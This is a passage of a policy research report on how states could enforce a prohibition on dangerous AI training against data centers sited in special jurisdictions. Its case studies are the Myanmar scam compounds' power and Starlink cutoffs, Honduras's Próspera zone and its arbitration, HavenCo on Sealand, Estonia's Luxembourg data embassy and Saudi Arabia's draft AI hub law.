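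Solar power was more useful to households than to the compounds. *War-torn Myanmar embraces solar to tackle power crisis*, a Reuters report carried by The Star in November 2025, quotes a rescue worker in Myawaddy saying that three out of four people relied on solar panels. A seller of solar panels and generators said that a household system with a battery cost less than $1,000 and would run essential appliances for four to five hours. A small diesel generator cost about $7,000, plus $50 to $100 a week for fuel. Justice For Myanmar, which published its analysis a month after the cut, could not find rooftop solar panels at any of the compounds. Offices that run thousands of computers around the clock would need many panels, and batteries for the night.

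### From Thai cables to Starlink

Thailand had been trying to cut off the compounds' internet access since 2023. Regulators removed illegal cables and told mobile companies to reduce their signals near the border. Many compound operators turned to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which needs a small terminal on the ground but no cable across the river.

Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* reports that eight large compounds in and around Myawaddy had 2,492 Starlink connections in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The data come from International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking organization. The switch to Starlink had begun before the February cuts (Thai police announced the seizure of 86 smuggled terminals in September 2024), but the cuts seem to have accelerated it.

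With Starlink, the compounds no longer needed Thai networks but depended on a company in the United States. On 21 October 2025 a SpaceX executive, Lauren Dreyer, announced that SpaceX had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected scam centers in Myanmar. Arab News' *SpaceX says ‘disabled’ 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers* notes that Dreyer did not say when, so the disconnections may have happened earlier. The total is close to the April count, but it does not show that SpaceX had disconnected all the compounds, because the two figures cover different areas and dates. The Stimson Center also mentions reports of terminals still working at KK Park and another compound. In November the U.S. Department of Justice issued seizure warrants for more terminals.

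Some operators still preferred a cable connection. Tomas (2026) reports in *Internet Cable Found Running to Myanmar Scam Compound* that in October 2026 Thai authorities found a high-speed line running across the border from Kanchanaburi Province, more than a year and a half after Thailand officially cut the connections.

### The harm to residents

Critics argue that the cuts punished residents rather than the compounds, which had generators and armed allies. In Tachileik, the power cut affected about 7,500 households, 45 schools and five hospitals, by local estimates. The head of Myawaddy's chamber of commerce warned that patients in intensive care could die if oxygen ran short, according to The Nation's *Myawaddy pleads for reprieve as crackdown cripples city* (2025). The chamber asked Thailand to restore power to hospitals and government offices and to allow one fuel truck for each of the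 town's roughly 20 filling stations.

Thai officials replied that they had to protect Thai citizens first. Online fraud was costing Thais about 80 million baht a day. Hospitals in Mae Sot, the Thai town opposite Myawaddy, prepared to take emergency patients. The interior minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said sales could resume if Myanmar officially promised to keep Thai electricity from the scam centers. These losses are a good reason to act against fraud, but they justify the power cuts only if the cuts reduced the fraud.

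There is some evidence that the cuts pushed the Karen BGF militia to act. The BGF handed over 61 people from KK Park and Shwe Kokko the day after the cuts. On 1 March it asked Thailand to restore electricity and fuel, and claimed to have rescued 7,141 foreigners, according to Karen News' *Karen BGF Asks Thai Government to End Electricity and Fuel Ban* (2025). The militia's figure is self-serving, but foreign governments did collect thousands of people. However, the militia was also under pressure from China, and Thai investigators were seeking arrest warrants for three of its leaders. Any of these pressures could have persuaded it to act.

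PEA says that it often has to disconnect a whole line, so cutting off the compounds inevitably affects legitimate users too. In 2023 it specifically cut the lines to Shwe Kokko and KK Park, but the compounds found other supplies. Justice For Myanmar proposes that PEA instead monitor the load on individual transformers and set a limit based on consumption before the scam centers arrived. Buildings that use a lot of power at all hours should be easy to distinguish from homes and shops in this data. The compounds could still have used generators under such a limit, but hospitals could have kept their electricity. SpaceX could be more selective than PEA, because it can disable one terminal and leave a clinic's terminal working.

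### Whether the supply resumed

Thailand set the power cut for six months, after which it would decide whether to extend it. Myanmar appealed for an early end, but the Chiang Rai Times reported that Thailand kept the restrictions in place after China urged it to. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement that PEA has reconnected the lines. The heavy use of solar panels in November 2025, three months after the original term ended, suggests that most of Myawaddy was still without Thai power then.

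Fuel had returned to Myawaddy by March 2026. Mizzima's *Fuel shortages paralyze Myawaddy and Tachilek* (2026) reports that the town's main filling stations, including those of the Thai company PTT, sold fuel until midday on 3 March. They closed during a world oil shortage, and residents blamed a new Thai export ban. However, The Nation's *Thailand clarifies oil exports to Lao PDR and Myanmar amid crisis* says the ban exempted Myanmar and Laos, which together were still receiving about 5 million liters a day. The exemption may have come after the stations closed, or sellers may have held fuel back to raise prices, as one resident of Tachilek suspected.

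Thailand tightened its controls again on 14 May 2026, when its defense minister signed an order to restrict goods that might support criminal networks across the border, according to The Nation (2026). Mae Sot became one of the controlled areas. Karen News' *Telecom scam networks in Myawaddy Township preparing to resume operations after relocation* (2026) describes scam operators still rapidly putting up new buildings that April in a village under the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army.

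### Why pressure worked better at Boten

China's campaign against Boten, which included a telephone cutoff and, by one account, a power cut in 2011, closed the casinos within about a year. It was more effective than Thailand's cuts mainly because China could keep customers away from the casinos. Myawaddy's scammers defraud people in many countries who never go near the Moei River, so Thailand had no comparable way to cut the compounds off from their victims, and the compounds still had enough income to pay for costlier power and internet service. An outside government would have the same difficulty with a data center whose users connected from abroad, and would have to focus on restricting its power, fuel, data links and equipment.

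Differences in cooperation from the host state explain less. Myanmar's government helped with both Thai cuts, while Lao telephone companies had helped Boten's casinos stay open. But Myanmar's help was inconsistent. Its government appealed for an end to the 2025 restrictions soon after its soldiers stopped the fuel trucks. The government also depended on the BGF to hold the border. The army could stop trucks on the road from central Myanmar, but the BGF controlled the riverbank, where smuggled fuel came in from Thailand.

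## Próspera: a private jurisdiction created by Honduran law

Próspera is a privately run jurisdiction on the Honduran island of Roatán, with a second site at La Ceiba on the mainland coast. An American company, Honduras Próspera, set it up under a 2013 law on employment and economic development zones (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). Unlike Yatai, which made up the legal title of its zone at Shwe Kokko, Próspera got its powers from the Honduran constitution and an act of Congress, and its owners defend those powers before international arbitrators. Honduras repealed the law in 2022 and its Supreme Court struck down the whole system in 2024, but Próspera was still signing business deals in July 2026.

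### How Honduras legalized private zones

The idea began with the American economist Paul Romer, who proposed "charter cities", new cities in poor countries with better rules than the surrounding state could offer. Romer wanted a trusted foreign government to guarantee those rules. Honduras amended its constitution in 2011 to allow such cities, but Romer left the project the next year, complaining that officials had hidden an agreement with investors from him. In the version Honduras eventually adopted, private investors took the place of the foreign government.

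Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history by a fierce critic of the zones, describes how that version became law. Opponents filed more than fifty legal challenges to the first scheme, and in October 2012 the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional. In December, Congress removed four judges who had sided with the challengers. In January 2013 it passed a new constitutional amendment for ZEDEs, and a detailed law followed eight months later. Juan Orlando Hernández, then the head of Congress, later became president of Honduras. An American court sentenced him to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

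Próspera's investors therefore had reason to know that the court had rejected a similar scheme, and that Congress had revived it only after removing judges. They can reply that the constitution permitted the zones by the time they arrived, and that the government had signed an agreement with their company.

### Who held which powers

The Congreso Nacional's 2013 *Ley Orgánica de las Zonas de Empleo y Desarrollo Económico (ZEDE)* makes the zones an inalienable part of Honduras and keeps them under the national government in matters of sovereignty, justice, territory, defense, foreign relations, elections, identity papers and passports. Otherwise they may set their own policies and rules. On paper, Honduras keeps more authority than Laos did at Boten, where the zone could issue identity cards. But other articles of the law give the zones some of these reserved powers, providing for special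 courts and for each zone to have its own police, investigators, prosecutors and prisons.

A national body, the Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices, approved each zone's rules. According to Tercera Información, its members were Hernández's trusted allies. Within Próspera, the company appointed four of the governing council's nine members. Important decisions needed a two-thirds majority, so the company could block them.

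Próspera sends most civil and commercial disputes to arbitration, in which private judges make binding decisions. Residents and firms accept this when they sign their agreement with the zone. The usual forum is the Próspera Arbitration Center, a company that is also one of the three claimants in the case against Honduras. Its arbitrators have included retired judges from Arizona. In June 2021 the Supreme Court created a special ZEDE jurisdiction modeled on English-style common law, which is foreign to Honduran legal tradition. Honduran criminal law still applied. Próspera has relied on private guards for everyday security, although the law allowed it to form a police force.

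The zone also sets and collects its own taxes, at low flat rates. The 2013 law requires it to pass 12 percent of its tax revenue to national funds. In the Golden Triangle zone, by contrast, the Lao state kept the right to collect taxes.

Unusually, Próspera lets firms in regulated industries, such as medicine and finance, choose the regulations they operate under. A firm can adopt the rules of a country on an approved list of mostly wealthy countries, or write its own rules and ask the zone to approve them. It can also operate without industry rules and rely on common-law liability, under which anyone it harms can seek damages. The firm also needs insurance, so an insurer that expects large claims can in effect stop a project by refusing to cover it.

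Medical companies have used this freedom, including Minicircle, an American startup that went to Próspera to test a gene therapy American regulators had not approved. An AI developer might similarly have chosen the rules of a country that set no limit on computing power. Liability and insurance would then be a weak check, because a company that can compensate an injured patient could not pay for a catastrophe. As with leased land in Laos, any treaty that Honduras joined would still have applied in the zone.

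### The arguments for and against private government

The founders present Próspera as a remedy for weak institutions. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial on the Merits* (2025), the investors' main filing in the arbitration, argues that the ZEDE system preserved Honduran sovereignty while attracting foreign investment. It also describes the zones as part of a decades-long series of experiments meant to solve the country's economic and political problems. Supporters of private cities generally reason that investors avoid poor countries because courts are unpredictable, permits are slow and officials want bribes. They argue that a company governing a small area can do better, and has a reason to, because its land gains value only if people choose to come. They add that everyone inside has agreed to the rules by contract, unlike citizens of an ordinary state, and can leave if they dislike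 them.

Critics reply that this sells the country to a few rich foreigners. In *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, Pineda (2026) calls the zone a small enclave state within an already weakened one, with courts and powers that compete with the national state's. Pineda argues that it grants privileges to billionaires while millions of Hondurans wait for hospitals, schools and drinking water, and wants investment in farming, public clean energy and small businesses instead. Pineda also says that the Satuyé site in La Ceiba is on Indigenous land and that nobody consulted the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people.

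The founders' appeal to consent is a good answer to complaints from residents, who signed a contract and can move out. It does not answer complaints from neighbors, who share the same water, electricity and roads but never agreed to the arrangement. Residents' freedom to leave also does not protect people elsewhere from what a firm does inside the zone. This matters little for a housing development but a great deal for dangerous technology.

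### Repeal and the arbitration claim

Xiomara Castro became president in January 2022 after campaigning against the zones. That April, Congress voted unanimously to repeal the ZEDE law. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but a constitutional amendment needs a second vote in the following year's session, and Congress never ratified this one. The constitution therefore still allowed the zones after the repeal.

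Próspera did not challenge the repeal in Honduran courts. In December 2022 its investors took the dispute to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's forum for claims by foreign investors against states. They relied on CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* reports that the investors alleged Honduras had expropriated their investment, denied them the minimum standard of treatment that international law requires, and treated them worse than investors from other countries.

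Honduras Próspera also cites a contract, the Agreement for Legal Stability and Investor Protection, which it signed with Honduras on 9 March 2021, less than nine months before the election that Castro won. In its main filing, the company says the ZEDE system guaranteed legal stability for fifty years. The 2013 law required that, if it were repealed, the old rules would continue for existing investors for at least ten years.

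The investors initially asked for $10.7 billion, about a third of what the Honduran economy produced in 2022. Honduras argued that the case could not go ahead because the investors had not tried its courts first, a condition it traced to a 1988 decree approving the ICSID convention. The arbitrators rejected this argument on 26 February 2025 in ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025). Mealey's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025) reported that they found the trade agreement did not require investors to go to local courts before starting arbitration.

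The investors have since reduced their claim to $1.6 billion, about 4 percent of Honduras's annual output, according to Law360's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026). Some reports still give the older figure, including El Mostrador's *Próspera* (June 2026). The reason for the reduction is unclear, but an opening claim is evidently a poor guide to what a state may have to pay. In the April 2026 decision that Law360 covered, the tribunal refused to hear Honduras's remaining objections separately because they overlapped too much with the main dispute. There appears to be no final award as of early December 2026.

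### The Supreme Court ruling

In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the ZEDE system unconstitutional, including the amendment that had created it. According to Pineda, the court found that the zones' autonomy affected essential parts of the country's territorial organization, justice system and economy. Congress's repeal had ended the law only from 2022 onward. *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (Quintero, 2026) reports that the court held the law invalid from the beginning, which would mean that Próspera never had any lawful powers.

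It is uncertain whether the arbitrators will accept this. Honduras can argue that an unconstitutional promise was void and that the investors took a known risk. The investors can answer that a state may not use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, and that the government that made the promise is legally the same one that now disowns it. Briceño's *La eliminación de zonas económicas especiales* examines the abolition of zones in Latin America through two legal ideas that favor the investors. One is that new law should not apply retroactively, and the other is the stabilization clause, a contract term that protects an investor from later changes in the law.

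### After the change of government in 2026

Nasry Asfura, whose National Party had created the zones, became president in January 2026. His government has not restored the ZEDE law, and *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, September 2026) still describes the zones as legally void. But the government's relations with Próspera have improved. According to Pineda, the economic development minister and Próspera's chief official, Jorge Colindres, signed an accord on 17 July recognizing the zone as an intermediary with international investors.

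On the same day, the foreign ministry announced that Honduras had ratified its return to ICSID, according to ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026). The Castro government had withdrawn in 2024, too late to stop the Próspera case. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) reports that membership resumed on 16 August and that the government hoped to attract foreign investment.

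Business at the zone had continued in the meantime. La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) describes Próspera's early July agreement with a subsidiary of Germany's Merck KGaA to promote biotechnology projects there.

If Colindres's July accord with a government minister was a truce, it lasted two months. In September Próspera swore in a "civil prosecutor", Alberto Hernández Franks. Lopez (2026), in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*, reports that the same government's chief lawyer, Dagoberto Aspra, at first considered talks with Próspera. By 21 September Aspra had instead filed a criminal complaint against Hernández Franks and Colindres for treason and usurping public functions. According to Quintero, Aspra reasoned that no appointment under the ZEDE system could be valid after the court's ruling.

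Próspera responded the next day by proposing talks with the state's lawyers and other institutions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede* (Ortega, 2026) reports that the head of the National Anticorruption Council, a watchdog group, had already called for talks and considered the ruling a starting point that left some matters unresolved. One such matter is what should happen to buildings, companies and contracts created under a law that the court says was never valid. The arbitrators planned to inspect the investments on Roatán and at La Ceiba in October.

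Próspera is still open more than four years after Congress abolished its legal basis, even though no militia protects it and Honduran police could reach it without crossing a front line. The authorities have mostly fought it with legal measures rather than force, and since 2026 they have disagreed about whether it should close.

Pineda's editorial lists data centers among the investments that Próspera will promote, but doesn't specify a company, size or opening date. There appears to be no published plan for an AI data center there.

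### Could a promise of stable rules block an AI ban?

If Honduras promised a data center's American owner fifty years of unchanged rules and then joined an AI prohibition, the building might suddenly lose most of its value. The owner could bring a claim for the money it had spent and perhaps the profits it had expected. A poor country that foresaw such a claim might hesitate to join the ban, or might join and enforce it slowly, an effect lawyers call regulatory chill.

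However, arbitrators could not order Honduras to let the data center keep training a prohibited system. Under CAFTA-DR, a tribunal can award only money or the return of property, and a state ordered to return property may pay for it instead. The owner would also have to deduct from its claim whatever it could recover by selling or moving the chips for permitted uses. Its loss should therefore be well below the full cost of the facility, although lost profits could increase the claim.

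Many investment treaties also allow regulation in the public interest. Under an annex to CAFTA-DR, nondiscriminatory measures to protect public health, safety or the environment do not count as indirect expropriation (destroying an investment's value without seizing it), except in rare circumstances. A general ban on dangerous AI training would fit this provision well because it would apply to every developer in the country, whereas the repeal of the ZEDE law targeted the zones.

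This defense succeeded in an earlier case under a similar treaty, but the ruling left an exception. California banned a gasoline additive that had contaminated drinking water, and Methanex, a Canadian company that made one of its ingredients, sought almost $1 billion from the United States. The arbitrators dismissed the claim in 2005, reasoning that a nondiscriminatory regulation for a public purpose is not normally expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor that it would not regulate in that way. A legal stability agreement is roughly that kind of promise. The annex to CAFTA-DR also covers only expropriation, so an investor could still argue that Honduras had treated it unfairly or broken its contract.

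An AI company with an ordinary lease in an SEZ would therefore have a fairly weak claim, while one with a signed stability agreement would have a much stronger one. The agreement might prevent a safety ban if it froze all regulation, but not if it only kept taxes low.

The Honduran case is weak evidence that the prospect of paying damages deters governments. Congress repealed the law despite the stability agreement, and the Supreme Court struck down the zones while a claim for $10.7 billion was pending. The friendlier policy came from the party that had created the zones, so fear of an award is not needed to explain it. The claim may still have discouraged officials from physically closing Próspera, since doing so could have increased the damages, but no public evidence establishes that it did.

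States that expect an AI prohibition could avoid much of the problem by exempting limits on AI from any new stability agreement. For agreements already in force, richer countries that join the prohibition could help pay the compensation. An award of $1.6 billion would be a serious burden for Honduras but a small expense for the large economies whose support a global ban would need anyway.

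## Data centers placed under special jurisdiction: HavenCo and data embassies

A few projects have used special legal status to protect computers. In 2000 an internet company called HavenCo put servers on Sealand, a former sea fort off England whose owners claimed it was an independent country. HavenCo is the nearest historical test of a data center sited to escape the law, and it had all but collapsed by 2003. States have since taken the opposite approach and agreed on special status openly. In a data embassy, one state agrees that a data center on its territory will be wholly or partly under another state's law. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, and in 2025 Saudi Arabia drafted a law that would extend the idea to companies.

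### HavenCo's bargain with Sealand

Sealand is a 120-by-50-foot platform on two concrete legs in the North Sea, seven miles from the English coast. Britain built it for antiaircraft guns in the Second World War. Roy Bates, who had run an unlicensed radio station, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a principality. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) is the fullest history and draws on British government files, company papers and the founders' accounts.

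Sealand's legal claim was weak. In 1968 an English court acquitted Bates of firearms charges because the platform lay outside British territorial waters, which then extended three miles. The judge found only that Parliament had not applied the firearms law that far out, and said that Parliament had the power to do so, but Bates's supporters treated the ruling as proof of independence. In 1987 Britain extended its waters to twelve miles, well past Sealand. Britain has claimed jurisdiction ever since but has not forced the family off, and no country recognizes Sealand as a state.

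HavenCo's founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, were programmers who wanted to build a "data haven", a place with good computers and very permissive laws. They ruled out Anguilla, the Caribbean island where they had met, because gambling and pornography were illegal there and a court could shut a company down. On Sealand they planned to accept almost any customer except spammers, hackers, money launderers and distributors of child pornography. They expected the typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep its records away from court orders, and they forecast revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year.

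In the terms used for the casino enclaves, the Bates family was the grantor and HavenCo the concession holder. HavenCo promised the family part of its equity and a schedule of large cash payments in return for space and a promise of tolerant laws. In its business plan, HavenCo called a breach of contract the "only risk" from the family and judged it unlikely because HavenCo's own staff would occupy the platform.

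### Cables and electricity on the platform

HavenCo's founders knew that Britain could cut a cable, so they planned links to several countries, with satellite as a backup. The cable to England was late, and its service provider then went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which took the connection down for two months. The satellite link that HavenCo used instead carried 128 kilobits per second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. Attackers who flooded the network with traffic sometimes knocked it offline for days.

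Sealand was not connected to the British electricity grid and generated its own power, presumably from fuel brought by boat like its other supplies. This was probably manageable because the load was small. HavenCo had told journalists that one leg of the fort held machine rooms filled with nitrogen to keep intruders out, but there was no nitrogen. Lackey later admitted that the company kept visitors away because there was almost nothing to see.

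### Why HavenCo failed

HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month in 2001, and Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as comparable hosting on land. Few customers needed to pay that much. American companies could legally host speech that was illegal in parts of Europe, and European companies could host gambling that was illegal in the United States. The Tibetan government in exile, an early HavenCo client, ended up with a host in Arkansas. Professional criminals could rent a server with a stolen credit card or hijack other people's computers. HavenCo roughly covered its day-to-day costs but not its growing debts.

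No government raided the platform or cut its connection, but existing law gave companies much less reason to host there. A company that stored its records on Sealand was still subject to the courts wherever it did business, and a judge could order it to produce the records and jail executives who refused. Gambling companies had to incorporate in their customers' countries to take payments there, and they then usually bought hosting there too. One HavenCo customer, which sold an unauthorized product for making IBM minicomputers run faster, later had to settle a lawsuit with IBM.

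The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu present HavenCo as a victory for national governments, which could act through banks and other intermediaries without touching the servers. Grimmelmann accepts this but adds that the company also had trouble with its landlord, the Bates family. An adviser to the family interfered in technical decisions and worried that HavenCo was damaging Sealand's reputation. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed streaming films from Sealand using legally purchased DVDs. The family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against them.

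Lackey decided to leave, and that November he agreed to let Sealand take over the company and start paying its debts. By his account, the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept his personal computers, while still owing him $220,000. Roy Bates's son Michael disputes this, and says he too put a lot of work into HavenCo and received almost nothing. The family kept the company going under much stricter rules, including a ban on copyright infringement, until its website went offline in 2008.

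When Honduras repealed their zone's law, Próspera's investors could take the country to international arbitration, but Lackey had no comparable option against Sealand. He could have sued in a British court, but a judgment against Sealand would probably have established that it was not sovereign, and HavenCo would have lost the only thing that distinguished it from a cheaper host in London. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed "not from too much law, but too little", because it depended on a promise that no independent institution would enforce.

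That conclusion explains the takeover well but is less convincing as the main reason for the company's failure. Customers had stayed away from the start, and Lackey considered the business stagnant before the family took control. With several hundred paying customers, HavenCo could have met its payments to the family and bought a better connection. The family might still have seized a profitable company, since it would have had more to gain.

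HavenCo never had a customer that Britain thought worth confronting, so its history offers little evidence of how Britain would have treated a dangerous one. Lackey expected the United States to destroy the platform within minutes if Osama bin Laden were on it. HavenCo's founders had planned to accept British law as a last resort, and Sealand's head of security regarded Britain as protection against foreign attackers. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter took the only man aboard to a hospital.

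HavenCo's commercial troubles are a poor guide to how an AI data center would fare while hiding from a global prohibition. HavenCo competed with cheap, legal hosts, but no legal host could take a prohibited training run. The data center also would not need customers if its owner wanted the trained model for itself. It would still face two of HavenCo's other difficulties. The owner, engineers and lenders would have homes and bank accounts in countries whose courts could act against them. The landlord could also seize the building, which would be worth far more than HavenCo's few racks of servers.

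### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps much of its government online, so losing its computers to an invasion or cyberattack would be a national emergency. To guard against this, it keeps copies of its data in Luxembourg, a friendly country. e-Estonia (2020), the country's official showcase for digital government, lists ten sets of data chosen for backup, including the population, land and business registries, the treasury's information system and court files. The servers are in a data center that the Luxembourg government owns, according to OECD OPSI, a public-sector innovation observatory.

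The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects ordinary embassies, but it is unclear whether it would cover a rack of servers in someone else's building. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* quotes Laura Kask, who worked on the project, as saying that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out. The prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg instead signed a separate agreement on 20 June 2017. Luxembourg's parliament voted for it that November, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023), the official file on the bill.

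The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), the bill that put the agreement to parliament, contains its full text. The main protections are as follows:

- **Premises.** Luxembourg's police, courts, soldiers and other officials may not enter without Estonia's approval. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action.
- **Equipment.** Estonia's servers and software licenses are immune from every form of legal process, so a creditor could not have them seized.
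- **Data.** Everything Estonia stores there counts as part of its state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or take.
- **Communications.** Estonia may encrypt its traffic, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict it. If a disaster interrupts communications, the site gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission.

Luxembourg must also give the premises the same protection as its own. According to the government's explanatory note, this means meeting NATO standards for physical security.

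These are large concessions, but they do not turn the room into Estonian territory. According to the note, the data center is not legally an embassy, and the agreement gives individuals no immunity. Luxembourg could therefore prosecute an Estonian technician who committed a crime there, although its police might need Estonia's permission to collect evidence from the room. International and European Union law govern the agreement, and Luxembourg's law fills any gaps. Estonia mainly gained protection from Luxembourg's power to enforce its laws inside the room.

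Article 7 forbids Estonia from using the protected premises in any way that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law. The purpose is to host Estonian data and information systems, and a very large AI training run for a private company would be hard to fit within it. If both countries had joined an AI prohibition, a prohibited run would also violate the article's requirement to comply with international law.

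Luxembourg would have to ask Estonia for access to inspect the data center. If talks failed, it could take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision would be binding. It could also end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice, which is longer than a developer would need for many training runs. Even then, Luxembourg would have to return the equipment and data to Estonia. If nobody could establish who represented Estonia, a provision apparently written for an occupation would require Luxembourg to protect them like its own archives until a legal representative appeared.

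These delays are meant to protect a registry backup, but they would be a serious weakness for a data center that might be training a prohibited system, unless the guest state had agreed to inspections in advance. Estonia could not disown the site, however, because it owns the equipment, names the representative who controls access and has promised Luxembourg in writing to respect international law.

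Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Both guest states are small and on friendly terms with Luxembourg, so these agreements are a limited test of how a data embassy would survive a serious dispute.

### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia proposed something like Estonia's arrangement on a commercial scale. Its communications regulator, CST (2025), opened a public consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and accepted comments for a month. The regulator described three models. The first would let foreign countries host their own data and services in the kingdom, and the other two would let large AI and cloud companies serve customers worldwide from there.

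The draft is mainly about jurisdiction over data centers. O'Connell points out in *KSA*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird, that the draft mentions AI only in its title and otherwise refers to "advanced technologies". That wording is broad enough to cover AI training, and the hubs could process data as well as store it.

The three types of hub differ in whose law applies and how much it covers. The table is based on summaries by several law firms, chiefly Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025).

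| Type of hub | Who would use it | Whose law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data and services | The law of that government's country, which the draft calls the guest country |
| Extended | A company serving its customers, under agreements that include one between Saudi Arabia and a guest country | The guest country's law inside the hub, and Saudi law for what the operator does elsewhere unless it has an exemption |
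| Virtual | Customers of a cloud company operating in Saudi Arabia | The law of a designated foreign state for the customers' content, and Saudi law for the rest of the business |

A private hub most closely resembles Estonia's data embassy and would have similar immunities. It could be an isolated section of a larger data center, according to EnterpriseAM's *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom under new draft*. Unlike anything in Luxembourg, an extended hub would give a private company the benefit of another country's law. The hub would still depend on an agreement between two governments, so an operator could not choose a lenient country that had not agreed to take part.

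The virtual hub has the weakest link to a foreign government. Only the customer's content would fall under the designated state's "exclusive jurisdiction", according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. That state's courts could issue orders about the content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them. The arrangement seems designed for questions such as whether a customer's emails must be handed to the police. It fits AI training less well because, although the training data and the finished model might count as content, the training also runs on the operator's chips, and the operator would remain under Saudi law.

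Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers could also end an arrangement to protect national security or if diplomatic relations with the other country ended, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025). Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) lists a 120-day transition, presumably to let customers move their data. That is about a sixth of the notice that Luxembourg must give Estonia. If Saudi Arabia wanted to comply with an AI prohibition, it could therefore act much faster than Luxembourg, at least on paper, and national security is a broad enough ground to cover a dangerous training run.

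The same power makes the hubs less attractive to the governments and companies they are meant for. Estonia stores copies of its data abroad so they will survive a crisis, but a diplomatic crisis could lead Saudi Arabia to close the hub. A company planning to train models for several years would have a similar worry, because 120 days is too short to rebuild a large data center elsewhere.

Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the draft by early December 2026. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a legal guide available in May 2026, says it had not become law. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), a July review of the kingdom's recent technology policies, lists nine new policies and consultations, mostly on AI and data, but not the hub law. The government may have dropped the draft or may still be revising it.

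Foreign companies are evidently willing to build data centers in Saudi Arabia before it lets them operate under another country's law. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned AI company, plan to provide up to 50 megawatts in the country's first "AI Zone" by 2028. That is about six times the amount in Shwe Kokko's old electricity contract with Thailand.

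### Laos's proposed AI zone

Some governments are planning AI zones within the ordinary SEZ system. In 2025, for example, Lao officials agreed to study an AI zone in Vientiane that would cover more than 150 hectares and use the country's renewable electricity. The site would be slightly smaller than the median SEZ worldwide and much smaller than the Golden Triangle concession, but it could easily fit a few large data centers. The electricity supply, rather than the area, would limit how many chips they could run.

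As of early December 2026, the study appears to have published no results, and no decree appears to have created the zone. The idea is less advanced than the data center planned at Boten, where the government had reported preparations for construction by August 2026.

If Laos creates the zone under its 2018 decree on SEZs, a state authority will oversee it, and Lao law and treaties will apply there as in the country's other zones. Enforcement would be easier than in the Golden Triangle zone because ministries are nearby and no established private operator already influences officials through its guards and payroll. That could change if one investor built the whole zone and began paying for its administration, as happened in Bokeo.

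### Who answers for the building

A government that suspected prohibited AI training in Estonia's part of the Luxembourg data center would know to question both countries, because Estonia is responsible for how it uses the equipment and Luxembourg for agreeing to host it. Both have diplomats, sign treaties and would lose something if other governments stopped trusting them. The same would be true of a private hub in Saudi Arabia. In an extended hub, a company would run the machines, but the guest country would have agreed to put them under its law and would find it hard to deny all responsibility.

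The groups that control Shwe Kokko have made no such commitments. Yatai is a company, the Karen National Army is not a state, and Myanmar, which could sign a treaty, does not control the city. The problem was milder at HavenCo, where Britain claimed the platform but mostly ignored it, and the family that controlled it represented a state nobody recognized. Who counts as responsible under a ban depends partly on how its jurisdiction rules are written, but no wording can give Myanmar's inspectors safe access to Shwe Kokko.

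Enforcement can still be difficult when a state is responsible for the data center. A powerful country that rejected an AI prohibition could put a data center on a friendly government's land and treat any raid as an attack on its own property. The private companies Kings Romans and Yatai could not make that threat. Diplomats would then do better to press the host government, which could refuse the hosting agreement or, if it had kept a termination power like the one in the Saudi draft, end it within months.

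Countries that join a prohibition could deal with most of this when they negotiate data embassies. The agreement could limit the site's electricity to what a government backup needs, which is far less than a large training run uses. In the agreement, the guest state could also consent to inspections in advance and allow the host to disconnect the power if inspectors were refused entry. Estonia would give up little by accepting these terms, because its registries do not need thousands of AI chips.

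## How a proposed ban on superintelligence would apply to a leased enclave

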